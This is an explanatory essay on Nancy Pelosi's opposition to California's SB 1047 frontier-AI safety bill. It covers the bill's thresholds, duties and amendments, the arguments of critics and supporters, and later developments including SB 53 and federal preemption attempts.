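# Nancy Pelosi's opposition to SB 1047, California's 2024 AI safety bill

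## What did SB 1047 require, and what did Pelosi say about it?

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill that would have placed safety duties on the companies building the largest AI models. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote it. Nancy Pelosi, also a Democrat, has represented San Francisco in Congress since 1987 and twice served as Speaker of the House. She came out against the bill on 16 August 2024, less than two weeks before its final votes. The legislature passed it anyway, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Wiener later ran for Pelosi's seat, after she had announced her retirement.

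Pelosi had supported an earlier state technology bill of Wiener's. In September 2018 she joined him at a press conference for his net neutrality bill, which set rules against internet providers favouring some traffic. In her office's transcript, *Pelosi Remarks at Press Conference in Support of California Senate Bill* (2018), she praises his "great leadership" on it.

### What the bill required

The bill applied to very few models. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the text that both houses finally passed, defined a "covered model" as one that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train and cost more than $100 million in computing at market prices. Further training of an existing covered model, known as fine-tuning, produced a new covered model only if it took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could change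 the operation thresholds but not the dollar thresholds, which would rise only with inflation. A start-up that spent $2 million adapting an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anybody can download) therefore had no duties as a developer.

All the bill's duties concerned "critical harm". The term covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. It also covered harm on that scale from a model acting with little human oversight, if the same conduct by a person would be a serious crime, and other harms of comparable gravity. The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere, and harm that the developer's model had not materially enabled.

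Before training a covered model, a developer had to secure it against theft and misuse, make it possible to shut down, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to include a procedure for testing whether the model, or versions others might derive from it, posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Before releasing the model, the developer had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable such harm, and record the tests in enough detail for an outsider to repeat them. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release the model. The developer also had to publish a redacted version of the protocol, undergo an outside audit every year from 2026, submit an annual compliance statement signed by a senior executive, and report any safety incident to the attorney general within 72 hours.

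The standard for most of these requirements was "reasonable care", the negligence-law term for the care a reasonable person would have taken in the same position. A developer did not have to prove its model safe. A court would consider the quality of the company's protocol, how faithfully the company had followed it, how it compared with rivals' protocols for similar models, and how rigorously the company had investigated the risks. None of these factors was conclusive, so a developer could not know in advance exactly what would meet the standard.

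Critics called the bill's shutdown requirement a "kill switch". It applied to the training of a covered model and to models and derivatives "controlled by" the developer, but not to copies that other people had downloaded and were running on their own machines. An analysis from the think tank Brookings lists the scope of the kill switch among the four most significant points on which opponents misrepresented the bill.

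Besides its rules for developers, SB 1047 required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough capacity to train a covered model, ask how they planned to use it, and be able to cut off their access.

The attorney general could sue over any violation, but civil penalties applied only to violations that caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum penalty for a first violation was 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, rising to 30 per cent for later violations. For a model that cost $100 million to train, those limits would be $10 million and $30 million. The attorney general could also seek damages and an injunction, which is a court order to stop. KQED's *Pelosi Blasts California AI Bill Heading to Newsom’s Desk as ‘Ill-Informed’* reported that the state could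 no longer sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe. That is overstated, because the attorney general could seek an injunction before any harm occurred.

The bill would have protected employees who took concerns to the attorney general or the state's labor commissioner, if they had reasonable cause to believe that their employer was breaking the rules or that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The second ground applied even to models too small for the rest of the bill to cover. Contractors and unpaid safety advisers would have had the same protection.

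The bill also proposed CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups. Supporters promised more in their press releases than the bill provided. It set up a consortium to design the cluster and report back by 2026, and even that depended on the legislature funding it in a later budget.

### The August amendments and the path to the veto

Much of this was new in mid-August. Nathan Calvin, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, went through the changes point by point. He was senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, so his descriptions are a supporter's, but the final text bears out the main ones. The amendments:

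- scrapped the Frontier Model Division, a proposed new state regulator, and gave its main tasks to an existing agency under a nine-member board;
- dropped the penalty of perjury for false compliance statements;
- ended civil penalties for violations that had caused neither harm nor imminent risk;
- replaced "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe with "reasonable care";
- removed a rule that developers and cloud providers publish uniform prices;
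- added the $10 million floor for fine-tuning.

Several of these changes answered requests from Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models. In *AI #78*, an issue of the newsletter thezvi, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who favoured the bill, compared Anthropic's letter with the amended bill and found that Wiener had rejected some requests, keeping the 72-hour reporting deadline and the customer checks at computing clusters. Mowshowitz also collected reactions from Samuel Hammond, who had earlier thought the bill went too far but now called it "very reasonable", and from the AI researcher and critic Gary Marcus. Marcus still supported the bill but was dismayed because he thought the state could now use it only after something had gone badly wrong.

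The main dates, all in 2024, run as follows.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 February | Wiener introduces the bill |
| 21 May | The state Senate passes it |
| 15 August | An Assembly committee approves it with Wiener's amendments |
| 16 August | Pelosi announces her opposition |
| 19 August | The amended text appears |
| 22 August | The Assembly amends the bill once more |
| 28 August | The Assembly passes it |
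| 29 August | The Senate gives final approval |
| 9 September | The bill goes to Newsom |
| 29 September | Newsom vetoes it |

Sources differ on the vote counts for SB 1047, but the bill passed both houses under all of them. The best-supported figure for the Assembly vote is 48 to 16, given in the entry on the bill at Kris Yotam's wiki. The roll call reproduced in FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, a bill-tracking page, also has 48 members voting yes. The enrolled bill gives the date of passage but no count. On the night of the vote, Ghaffary (2024) reported 41 to 9 for Bloomberg, and KQED reported 41 to 16. Forty-one is a bare majority of the 80-seat Assembly, and members may add their votes after the result is clear, which probably explains these early counts. Wiener's office gave 49 to 15 in *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes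 Assembly*. For the final Senate vote, his office gave 29 to 9 in *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, while the wiki gives 30 to 9.

### Pelosi's statement of 16 August

In the *Pelosi Statement in Opposition to California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), which her office published on her House website, Pelosi began by writing that AI had been a central concern of President Biden and Congress for several years. Both chambers had brought in academics, entrepreneurs and others early on to discuss its opportunities and challenges. She wrote that this review was coming down to "if and what standards and guardrails should Congress legislate", so by her account Congress had not yet decided whether to legislate at all. A bipartisan House task force led by two Californians, Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte, was continuing the work.

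She then turned to the bill, which she called "well-intentioned but ill informed", the phrase that made the headlines. She attributed this view to "many of us in Congress" and named some of them. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, had expressed "serious concerns" to Wiener. Anna Eshoo and Ro Khanna, who both represented parts of Silicon Valley, had joined other House members in a letter asking Newsom to oppose the bill. Pelosi herself wanted California to lead on AI in a way that protected "consumers, data, intellectual property and more", and she said SB 1047 was "more harmful than helpful in that pursuit".

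Pelosi referred readers seeking "a better path" to Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist whom she called the "Godmother of AI". The only concrete harm in Pelosi's statement comes from Li. According to the passage quoted in The Voice of San Francisco, Li had warned of "significant unintended consequences that would stifle innovation" and damage the American AI ecosystem. Pelosi did not explain how this damage would come about.

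She ended by writing that California's legislature had many other AI proposals before it, and that reviewing them all would show the best way forward. In her last lines, quoted in Silicon Republic's *Nancy Pelosi latest to oppose California AI safety bill* (2024), she called for "legislation that is a model for the nation and the world" and wrote of a chance to enable "small entrepreneurs and academia – not Big Tech – to dominate".

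Pelosi relied on other people's judgment of SB 1047 and said very little about the bill itself. She did not cite any specific provision, such as the $100 million threshold, the testing duties, the shutdown requirement or the attorney general's powers, and she did not say what change would have won her over. Senior legislators normally rely on others in this way, and Lofgren's committee did have jurisdiction over AI, but readers have to look to Lofgren, the House letter and Li for the reasons.

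The criticism Pelosi cited was also of the earlier bill. Li's article appeared in Fortune on 6 August. Lofgren's letter to Wiener, which the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) posted, is dated 7 August, and the House members' letter is dated 15 August, the day of the amendments. Pelosi did not mention that Wiener had just changed the bill, perhaps because the amended text was not out for another three days. The amendments probably made little difference to her allies. Lofgren, whose later comments appear in thezvi, thought the amended bill "considerably better" and still opposed it.

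Pelosi's closing lines show that she wanted California to pass an AI law good enough for others to copy, and was not asking the state to wait for Congress. She did not say what the law should contain, beyond hoping that it would favour small firms and universities over the largest companies. SB 1047 appeared to favour them too, since its duties applied only to developers of models costing at least $100 million to train, and it planned a public computing cluster. Her objection therefore depends on the bill harming small developers indirectly, in the way Li described.

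Pelosi discussed the bill again on 29 August, the day after the Assembly vote, on KQED's radio programme Forum. She said California was "the birthplace of AI", with the technical knowledge and the entrepreneurs, and so had a responsibility "to do the right thing". It should not pass "a bill that does not do the job", she said. Her complaint that the bill would not work differed slightly from her statement on 16 August that it would do more harm than good. KQED does not quote her explaining what the job was or where the bill fell short, or discussing the amendments, whose text had been public for ten days. When the conversation turned to her motives, she said she did not want California "going down a bad path on something this serious".

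### Wiener's reply

Wiener quickly responded to the August statement, writing that he had "enormous respect" for Pelosi but "I respectfully and strongly disagree with her statement", according to TechCrunch's *Nancy Pelosi criticizes California AI bill as ‘ill-informed’*. He described the bill as a "straight-forward, common-sense, light-touch" measure in line with Biden's executive order on AI. It applied only to the largest developers and asked them to "perform basic safety testing on massively powerful AI models". He said all the large labs had already promised to run these tests, which he called "the same safety tests that some are now claiming would somehow harm innovation".

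LAist reports that over the previous year major AI companies had reached voluntary agreements with the White House, and with government leaders in Germany, South Korea and the United Kingdom, to test their models for dangerous capabilities. According to the summary in thezvi, Wiener responded to Pelosi's appeal to the authority of the "Godmother" of AI by citing Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the "Godfathers of AI", who both supported the bill. He also pointed to the feedback he had taken from open-source developers, and to earlier cases in which California had legislated first and Congress had followed.

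Wiener had the stronger argument on testing. Pelosi had not said which duty was harmful, and the labs had already volunteered for the central one. But he understated what the bill required. A company that breaks a voluntary promise pays no civil penalty, while penalties under the bill could run to tens of millions of dollars. The bill also added yearly outside audits, the 72-hour deadline, the shutdown requirement and a standard of care that a court would apply after the fact. The customer checks applied to operators of computing clusters, who might not be AI developers. "Light-touch" is a fair description compared with the earlier version, which Wiener had amended the day before Pelosi wrote, but it is harder to defend if it means that the bill only held companies to their word.

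## Would the bill have harmed innovation?

Pelosi borrowed her argument about innovation from Li and Lofgren. Li (2024), in *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm*, predicted damage to start-ups, universities and the public sector. A day later, Lofgren made a similar case in a letter to Wiener, posted by the House Science Committee Democrats, and added that the bill lacked a scientific basis. Wiener answered her on 11 August. The week after Pelosi's statement, Encode Justice, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, published *Setting the Record Straight*, an open letter by Sunny Gandhi answering Pelosi and the eight House members who had written to Newsom.

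### Liability for other people's misuse

Li wrote that the bill would hold both the person who misused a model and its original developer liable. She argued that developers cannot foresee every use of their models, so they would "pull back and act defensively". Small companies can work with advanced models because bigger companies release them for free, and Lofgren expected the bigger companies to stop if they were held responsible for other people's misuse. She also cited a July 2024 report by a federal agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advised the government to monitor open-weight models but not restrict them for the time being.

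Li describes the liability too broadly. Under SB 1047, a developer would not have been liable for ordinary fraud or a faked video made with its open model, because neither is a critical harm. Even after a catastrophe, the developer was liable only if it had broken one of its duties, most of which came down to reasonable care. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) stressed in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* that the bill did not make companies strictly liable, meaning liable regardless of fault. According to the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, negligence law already requires everyone to take reasonable care. However, some of the protection was added after Li wrote. Calvin lists the amendments of 15 August, nine days after Li's article, as including the rule that a developer must itself have caused or materially enabled the harm.

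Wiener did not address liability for misuse in his answer to Lofgren. Gandhi did, saying that anyone who spent more than $10 million fine-tuning an open model would become responsible for the result. That is roughly right, but it would rarely have helped the original developer, who would have remained responsible below that threshold. Most people who adapt open models spend far less than $10 million.

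The newsletter writer Dean Ball explained the disagreement better than Li or Lofgren had. In Hyperdimensional's *SB 1047 is Amended*, he objected that a developer had to take reasonable care over versions of its model that other people made. He wrote that people could trick nearly all models into giving instructions for a cyberattack, and that only a court could settle whether the instructions were "precise" enough to count. Protecting an open model against harmful fine-tuning might also make it perform worse, and the bill did not say how much performance a developer had to give up. Ball feared the result would be close to strict liability.

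Two provisions in the bill the California Legislature passed support part of his worry. Developers would have had to test for risks from later modification, which for an open-weight model means assuming that somebody will remove the safeguards. The bill would also have voided any contract term that shifted liability under it to users, so a company could not have used a licence to pass that liability on to whoever downloaded its model. Open-source software has long relied on such waivers.

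A weaker objection, made in an article at Tech Policy Press, was that the duty to trace a model's actions back to it would require surveillance that no open developer could carry out. The enrolled bill required developers only to take reasonable care to make such tracing possible "to the extent reasonably possible".

The bill would have stopped a company from publishing a covered model whose tests showed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, as its supporters wanted. Li and Lofgren must have feared that cautious lawyers would also block safe releases. That is plausible, given how much the bill left to the courts, but neither offered evidence of how many releases it would affect.

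### The shutdown requirement

Li wrote that every model over the threshold would need a "kill switch", and that programmers would hesitate to build on software that others could delete. She thought this requirement would "devastate the open-source community" and hurt students who learn by studying open-weight models. Lofgren also argued that no entrepreneur would build a product on a model if its developer "could pull the plug at any time".

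Wiener correctly replied that the duty ended for any copy the developer had released to others. A student who had downloaded a model could have kept it running whatever the developer did. The mistaken belief that the duty continued probably came from the bill's original wording. According to *SB 1047*, in the newsletter accountableai, that wording was incompatible with open models, and a later version limited the duty to machines in the developer's custody or control. Wiener was already describing the narrower rule as the existing one by 11 August, before the last major amendments.

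The requirement did apply to models that a company runs on its own servers and rents out. But the owner of such a model can already withdraw it, and many entrepreneurs build on these services anyway. The bill also posed a smaller risk that neither Li nor Lofgren mentioned. It required computing clusters to be able to cut off their largest customers, including any models those customers were running, though a small start-up would not rent on that scale.

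### A $150 million model and a start-up

Suppose a large firm spends $150 million on computing to train a model with more than 10^26 operations, then publishes the weights. If a start-up downloads and fine-tunes the model, the start-up's duties under the bill would depend on how much it spends on fine-tuning.

| Duty | Start-up spends $2 million | Start-up spends $12 million and uses at least 3 × 10^25 operations |
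|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care over the fine-tuned model | Large firm | Start-up |
| Safety protocol, testing and yearly audit | Large firm, whose tests must allow for modification by others | Large firm for its own model, start-up for the new one |
| Ability to shut down the start-up's copies | Nobody | Start-up |
| Maximum penalty for a first violation | $15 million for the large firm | $15 million for the large firm; $1.2 million for the start-up, or more if a court also counted the original training |

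If a terrorist used the $2 million version to build a weapon, the attorney general would ask whether the large firm had taken reasonable care before publishing the weights.

A start-up that spends $12 million on fine-tuning takes on all the duties at once only if it also passes the operations threshold, a condition Gandhi left out. The bill's main thresholds were 10^26 operations and $100 million, which implies a price of $1 per 10^18 operations. At that price, $12 million buys 1.2 × 10^25 operations, less than half of the 3 × 10^25 the fine-tuning rule required, so the start-up would still be exempt and the large firm still responsible. But computing is getting cheaper, and in his *Guide to SB 1047*, Mowshowitz expected 3 × 10^25 operations to cost less than $10 million by January 2027. From then on, the dollar threshold would determine whether the start-up was covered.

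The definition of a "covered model derivative" was also loosely drafted. Taken literally, it included fine-tuned copies only if the fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million, which would leave out the $2 million version. The bill was plainly meant to make the large firm responsible for cheap fine-tunes, and Mowshowitz and the section-by-section summary both describe it that way, but a defence lawyer could have argued otherwise from the literal wording.

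On direct costs, SB 1047 favoured small firms over Big Tech, as Pelosi hoped to do. The large firm would have paid for the audits and faced the penalties, while a start-up spending $2 million on fine-tuning would have got a tested model for free. A company that can spend $12 million on computing for one round of fine-tuning is no longer very small. But the start-up would have needed the large firm to publish the model's weights, and the large firm would have got no legal benefit from doing so. Pelosi's objection therefore depends on Lofgren's prediction that the large firm would not release its weights.

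Universities were even further from the bill's reach. Li conceded that academic models fell below the threshold but argued that they would cross it if public investment in AI grew. A university would have to spend more than $100 million on a single model to cross it, and it is hard to see why it should be free to skip safety tests on a model that size. Even then, public universities might have been exempt, because the bill defined a developer as a "person" and its list of persons ended with "any other nongovernmental organization". Li's own university, Stanford, is private, so it would not have been exempt on those grounds. Lofgren supported the plan for CalCompute.

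### Testing without settled standards

Lofgren wrote that the science of AI safety was "still in its infancy". She said the bill required firms to follow guidance that "does not yet exist" from industry and from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency. Without standard tests, no developer could confirm whether its model could cause a critical harm, yet the bill based developers' liability on this.

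Gandhi disputed this claim for two reasons. The more important one, that the bill didn't require developers to follow industry practice or NIST's guidance, is right. The enrolled bill only required them to "consider" both. Gandhi's other reason was that NIST had published guidance in July 2024, though Wiener more carefully described that document as a detailed draft. Wiener also pointed to the labs' existing promises to test, and said a legislature that waited for completely clear standards would never legislate.

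Lofgren's underlying point still holds after the correction. A developer could run every test it knew of and still not learn whether its model was dangerous, and a judge would decide years later whether the effort had been reasonable. In Hyperdimensional, Ball raised a related concern: he expected the state's voluntary guidance to become mandatory in practice. However, the law requires reasonable care in many fields where the science is unsettled, and the bill would have compared each developer with others building similar models, which would have given some protection to a company that kept up with its peers. Bengio also argued, in a commentary that Fortune (2024) ran nine days after Li's, that the bill would encourage research into AI safety. If companies have to test their models, someone will work on better tests. But in the first year or two of the law, companies would have faced the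 uncertainty before that research produced better tests.

### Were the harms hypothetical?

Li called it "most alarming" that the bill left out bias and deepfakes. Lofgren wrote that it also neglected misinformation, the environment and lost jobs, and that there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties or helping people make weapons.

Gandhi conceded that SB 1047 did not deal with present harms, and argued that California needed laws for both present and future ones. Wiener explained that California's legislature usually considers bills one at a time, while Congress often bundles related proposals. He listed nine other AI bills before the legislature, on subjects such as election deepfakes, sexual images and automated decisions, and noted that some of the companies fighting SB 1047 opposed those bills too. The other bills refute the complaint that present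 harms were being neglected. Pelosi herself had mentioned the many other AI proposals in Sacramento, so she knew that SB 1047 was not the state's only response to AI.

The dispute over catastrophic harm was about evidence, which was scarce in 2024. Wiener cited the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who expected models to be able to create new pathogens soon, and pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic had both identified weapons as a potential threat from their own models. Bengio and colleagues admitted that the nature and timing of the risks were uncertain, but thought some could appear "within years, rather than decades". They predicted that within a year it would be clearer that rejecting the bill had been a mistake.

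After his veto, Newsom convened a group, which Li helped to lead, to advise him on AI rules. Senator Scott Wiener's office, in *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, quotes the group's final report of June 2025, which found more evidence that AI models add to the risk of novices making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The evidence had grown even since the group's draft that March. The group endorsed no particular bill, and Li could accept the risk and still consistently think SB 1047 was a bad way to deal with it. But the finding makes it much harder to cite her as an authority for the view that the risks were imaginary.

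The clearest evidence on cyberattacks came on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced that it would not make its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. In one case it combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to take complete control of a machine. Anthropic gave access to large technology companies and more than 40 other organisations so that they could fix their software first.

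Anthropic has reasons to advertise the power of its product, and a month later Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) reported that some security specialists thought the alarm was overblown. But outside tests support a good part of Anthropic's account. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, found a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks.

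Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a June review of the public evidence, distinguishes between two skills an attacker needs, finding flaws and exploiting known ones. On an index of about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure exploitation, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of three to 13 months. The gain in finding flaws was unclear. Serious flaws recorded at 21 major organisations in May were 262 per cent above the 2025 baseline, but spending on the search had also jumped, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws. In curl, which is heavily audited software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI still concluded that wide access to such models would force defenders to patch software much faster to prevent a big rise in successful attacks.

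None of this is a critical harm as the bill defined it, and neither Anthropic nor Epoch AI reports damage on that scale. But the capability now exists, and outsiders have measured it. According to *5 Takes on Mythos*, in the newsletter foxphilip, the International AI Safety Report discussed AI cyberattacks as largely hypothetical in 2025 and described real ones in 2026, including semi-autonomous attacks by state-level actors. Lofgren could reasonably say in 2024 that the evidence was thin. But she also acknowledged that the risks of releasing dangerous models might justify the bill's precautions. She rejected them on "current evidence", and that reason is weaker now.

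The same events cast doubt on how much a state law could have achieved. Anthropic tested its model, judged it dangerous and held it back without SB 1047, so the bill would have mattered for a company less willing to do so. In June, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the US and four other English-speaking countries, issued a warning. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, reads it as an admission that nobody can now keep these abilities out of the wrong hands. A California law cannot stop a foreign developer with no business in the state from publishing an equally capable model.

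### Would companies have left California?

Lofgren saw "a real risk" that companies would incorporate elsewhere or decline to release models in California. She cited Meta, which had just withheld its most advanced multimodal models, which handle images and sound as well as text, from the European Union because of the rules there.

Wiener replied that the bill applied to any developer doing business in California, wherever it was based, and that the same prediction about the state's privacy law had proved wrong. Gandhi quoted AnnaLee Saxenian, a Berkeley scholar of regional economies, who expected reasonable regulation to strengthen Silicon Valley. Neither addressed Lofgren's best evidence, which was Meta's willingness to withhold a particular product from a very large market. On Wiener's reading of SB 1047, however, Meta could have escaped the bill only by leaving the California market entirely,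 because it would still have been doing business in the state if it had withheld just one model.

California has since adopted a milder law, SB 53, whose main duties took effect on 1 January 2026 (National Law Review, *California’s SB 53*, 2026). AI companies have not fled, and many have expanded. *SF leads nation in trimming office vacancy rate as AI drives demand* (The Real Deal, 2026) reports that San Francisco's office vacancy rate fell from 34.7 to 29.7 per cent in the year to the second quarter of 2026, the largest drop in any major US city, mainly because AI firms were expanding. Anthropic has taken nearly a million square feet in the city's Financial District, including a 13-year lease on a building it will move into during 2027 (Kaufman, *San Francisco's AI Rebound Is Real, and So Is the Concentration Risk*, 2026). Anthropic's total staff grew from 940 at the end of 2024 to about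 5,300 in September 2026. Companies including OpenAI are also taking large leases in Silicon Valley (Neely, *This time, San Francisco’s office boom is flowing south*, 2026).

On the other side, Silicon Valley Leadership Group's *AI and California's Future* (2026), an industry association report, puts California's share of US technology layoffs in 2025 at 43 per cent, or about 73,500 jobs, while Texas had led the states in technology job growth the year before. But these figures cover the whole technology sector and date from before SB 53 took effect. Some billionaires and their companies also left before then, and heise online's *Missing Link* connects their departures to a proposed one-off tax of 5 per cent on the wealth of billionaires who lived in California before 1 January 2026. A company's departure around that date is therefore weak evidence against AI regulation unless the company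 gives regulation as its reason.

The boom is good evidence that a state AI law does not by itself drive developers away. It is only a partial test of SB 1047, because SB 53 works by disclosure. Large developers must publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents, but Senator Scott Wiener's office states that the law creates no new liability for harm caused by AI. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted that SB 53, unlike SB 1047, did not require developers to be able to shut a model down. Li and Lofgren had based their case on liability and the shutdown requirement. Less than a year of experience with SB 53, during an investment boom strong enough to hide a modest cost, cannot show how companies would have responded to either. Office leases also don't show whether a company like Meta would have kept publishing its weights under SB 1047.

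## Should Congress or California set the rules?

Pelosi's statement mentioned Congress's own work on AI but asked California for a better bill, and she never said that the state should leave AI regulation to Congress. Lofgren and Eshoo, two of the colleagues she had named, made that argument explicitly. On 19 August 2024, three days after her statement, they urged the legislature not to approve SB 1047, even as amended, in a letter to California Assembly Speaker Robert Rivas that Pelosi did not sign.

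### The argument for deference

Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) wrote that state legislatures "should defer to the federal legislative efforts" on some subjects because the federal interest in them is so substantial, and that SB 1047 dealt with such subjects. They argued that if California restricted the release of a dangerous derivative model, somebody could publish it in another state and Californians could download it from there. To stop AI from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, they preferred federal controls on the physical tools that weapon-makers need. They also pointed out that AI crosses national borders and that only the federal government can negotiate with other countries about it.

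Lofgren and Eshoo based part of their case on expertise. Lofgren's committee had held 15 hearings since 2019 with the risks of AI as a major focus, and both women had helped to write the National AI Initiative Act of 2020. But the achievements they listed from that work, such as NIST's risk management framework, were research programmes and voluntary guidance, and none required a company to test a model. They were asking California to defer to rules that Congress was still "contemplating".

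The point about other states is weaker than it looks, because the bill covered any developer doing business in California. A large company could not have escaped it by uploading a model from Texas. Lofgren and Eshoo were right that someone with no business in California could have avoided it. A federal law would have a smaller gap of the same kind, since Americans can also download models that foreign companies publish.

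Controls on physical tools make sense for weapons, because an attacker with excellent instructions still needs materials and equipment. But these controls do nothing to stop cyberattacks on infrastructure, which SB 1047 also covered. Lofgren and Eshoo did not explain why the country could not have both the federal controls and a state testing law. Their point about diplomacy is true, but they named no negotiation that SB 1047 would have obstructed.

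They admitted that they had often taken the other side. They had "acted vigorously" to protect California's privacy laws and its exemptions under the Clean Air Act from preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. Personal data and air pollution cross state lines too, so crossing state lines can't be what makes AI different. National security is a better reason to treat AI differently, since defending the country against weapons of mass destruction is more clearly a federal job than regulating car exhaust.

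Lofgren and Eshoo's clean-air example undermines their case. The Clean Air Act sets national limits on vehicle emissions and lets California seek permission to set stricter ones. They had therefore defended the state's right to go beyond an existing federal standard, whereas on AI they wanted it to wait for a federal standard that did not yet exist.

### The replies

Wiener had made his main reply before they wrote, in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (Wiener, 2024). He told Lofgren that, apart from the TikTok ban, Congress had passed no major technology legislation "since computers used floppy disks". That is an exaggeration, but his three examples were sound. Congress had not passed a general data privacy law, protections against the harms of social media, or a net neutrality law, and California had legislated on all three. Pelosi had stood beside him in 2018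 to promote the net neutrality bill, so she did not object in principle to California regulating a national technology.

Gandhi, writing for Encode Justice, added that Congress could override SB 1047 by passing its own law, and that Pelosi and the others should write federal legislation if they thought state action inappropriate. Gandhi is right about the law, so SB 1047 could not have stopped Congress from setting different rules. This also makes waiting look worse, because federal action may take years and Congress could correct a state law passed too early.

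A better argument for deferring to Congress than those in the letter is that California's legislators would in practice have set safety rules for the whole country, including for people who cannot vote them out, because few large developers could afford to give up the California market. This is a real objection, but it applies equally to the privacy laws that Lofgren and Eshoo had defended.

In the wider debate over preemption, supporters fear that a patchwork of state rules will hurt innovation, according to the think tank Carnegie Endowment (2025). Opponents think AI is changing so fast that it is better to try different policies than to have a single one. They also note that states already regulate many of the fields in which people use AI, such as policing and education. This last point does little to support SB 1047, because the bill would have regulated how companies build and release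 models, and no state had long experience of that.

### Congress tries to stop the states

The task force that Pelosi had mentioned did not lead to a law on AI safety. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez complained that Congress had passed none of the legislation the task force discussed, according to The Markup's *Congress moves to cut off states' AI regulations* (2025). California Democrats wrote in a letter that the task force had recommended studying existing federal and state rules and had acknowledged the risks of a moratorium on state rules (Office of Rep. Doris Matsui, *Matsui Leads CA Colleagues in Opposing AI Moratorium in Reconciliation Bill*, 2025).

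House Republicans went ahead with a moratorium anyway, putting a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws into a large budget bill. The House passed the bill by 215 votes to 214 on 22 May 2025, as the privacy professionals' association IAPP reported in *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate*. The ban exempted laws with criminal penalties but covered most others that restricted or regulated AI. The Senate's version made the ban a condition of receiving certain federal broadband money, according to Cantwell's *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws*. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Pelosi's vote on the House bill doesn't show her views on AI, because the moratorium was a small part of the bill.

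Many opponents of the ban still wanted Congress to act. In May, California legislators from both parties wrote that they recognised the "undesirability" of a patchwork of state rules and would support targeted federal regulation of high-risk AI, according to the Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *Bipartisan Coalition Defends California’s Role in Responsible AI Innovation* (2025). Until Congress acted, they wanted states to keep testing solutions that it could copy. For example, according to the California Democrats' letter, the federal Take It Down Act, which Trump had recently signed, drew on five years of state efforts to criminalise sharing sexual images without consent, including those made with AI.

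### SB 53 and Pelosi's later position

With the moratorium gone, California was free to enforce SB 53, which Newsom signed that September. The law includes whistleblower protections and a plan for CalCompute, both of which Lofgren and Eshoo had told Rivas they would support when they wrote about SB 1047. It also includes public reporting by developers, which they had told him was a "positive change". It leaves out the shutdown and liability rules that Lofgren had attacked.

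Republican leaders soon tried again. Reports emerged on 17 November 2025 that they might attach preemption to the annual defence bill, and President Trump backed the idea the next day, according to *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (Alvarez, 2025), published by the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. On 26 November Matsui, a Democrat from Sacramento, sent congressional leaders a letter of protest with about 80 signatures, including Pelosi's (Matsui, 2025).

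The signers opposed a moratorium in the defence bill and an executive order that Trump was reportedly preparing. They called SB 53 a "common-sense framework" that protected the public "without slowing innovation or overburdening smaller developers", and praised its potential to fit with later federal standards.

This letter is the best evidence of where Pelosi stood after 2024, but she was one of many signers and Matsui led the effort. Pelosi does not appear to have published anything of her own about SB 53 or preemption. Her signature is compatible with her opposition to SB 1047, because she had asked California for a law that others could copy and could have thought that SB 53, unlike SB 1047, was such a law.

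Pelosi's confidence in Congress in August 2024 is hard to reconcile with a complaint she signed fifteen months later, which said the federal government had yet to enact, "or even seriously discuss", a comprehensive law on AI safety or accountability. Republicans had won the White House and the Senate by then, and she may have reasonably expected more from a different government. But Wiener had warned Lofgren that Congress might fail to act whatever its members intended.

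Of the eight House members who had written to Newsom against SB 1047, Khanna and Ami Bera also signed Matsui's letter. Eshoo and Tony Cárdenas had left Congress by then. Lofgren, Scott Peters, Lou Correa and Nanette Barragán did not sign, but that does not mean they supported a moratorium.

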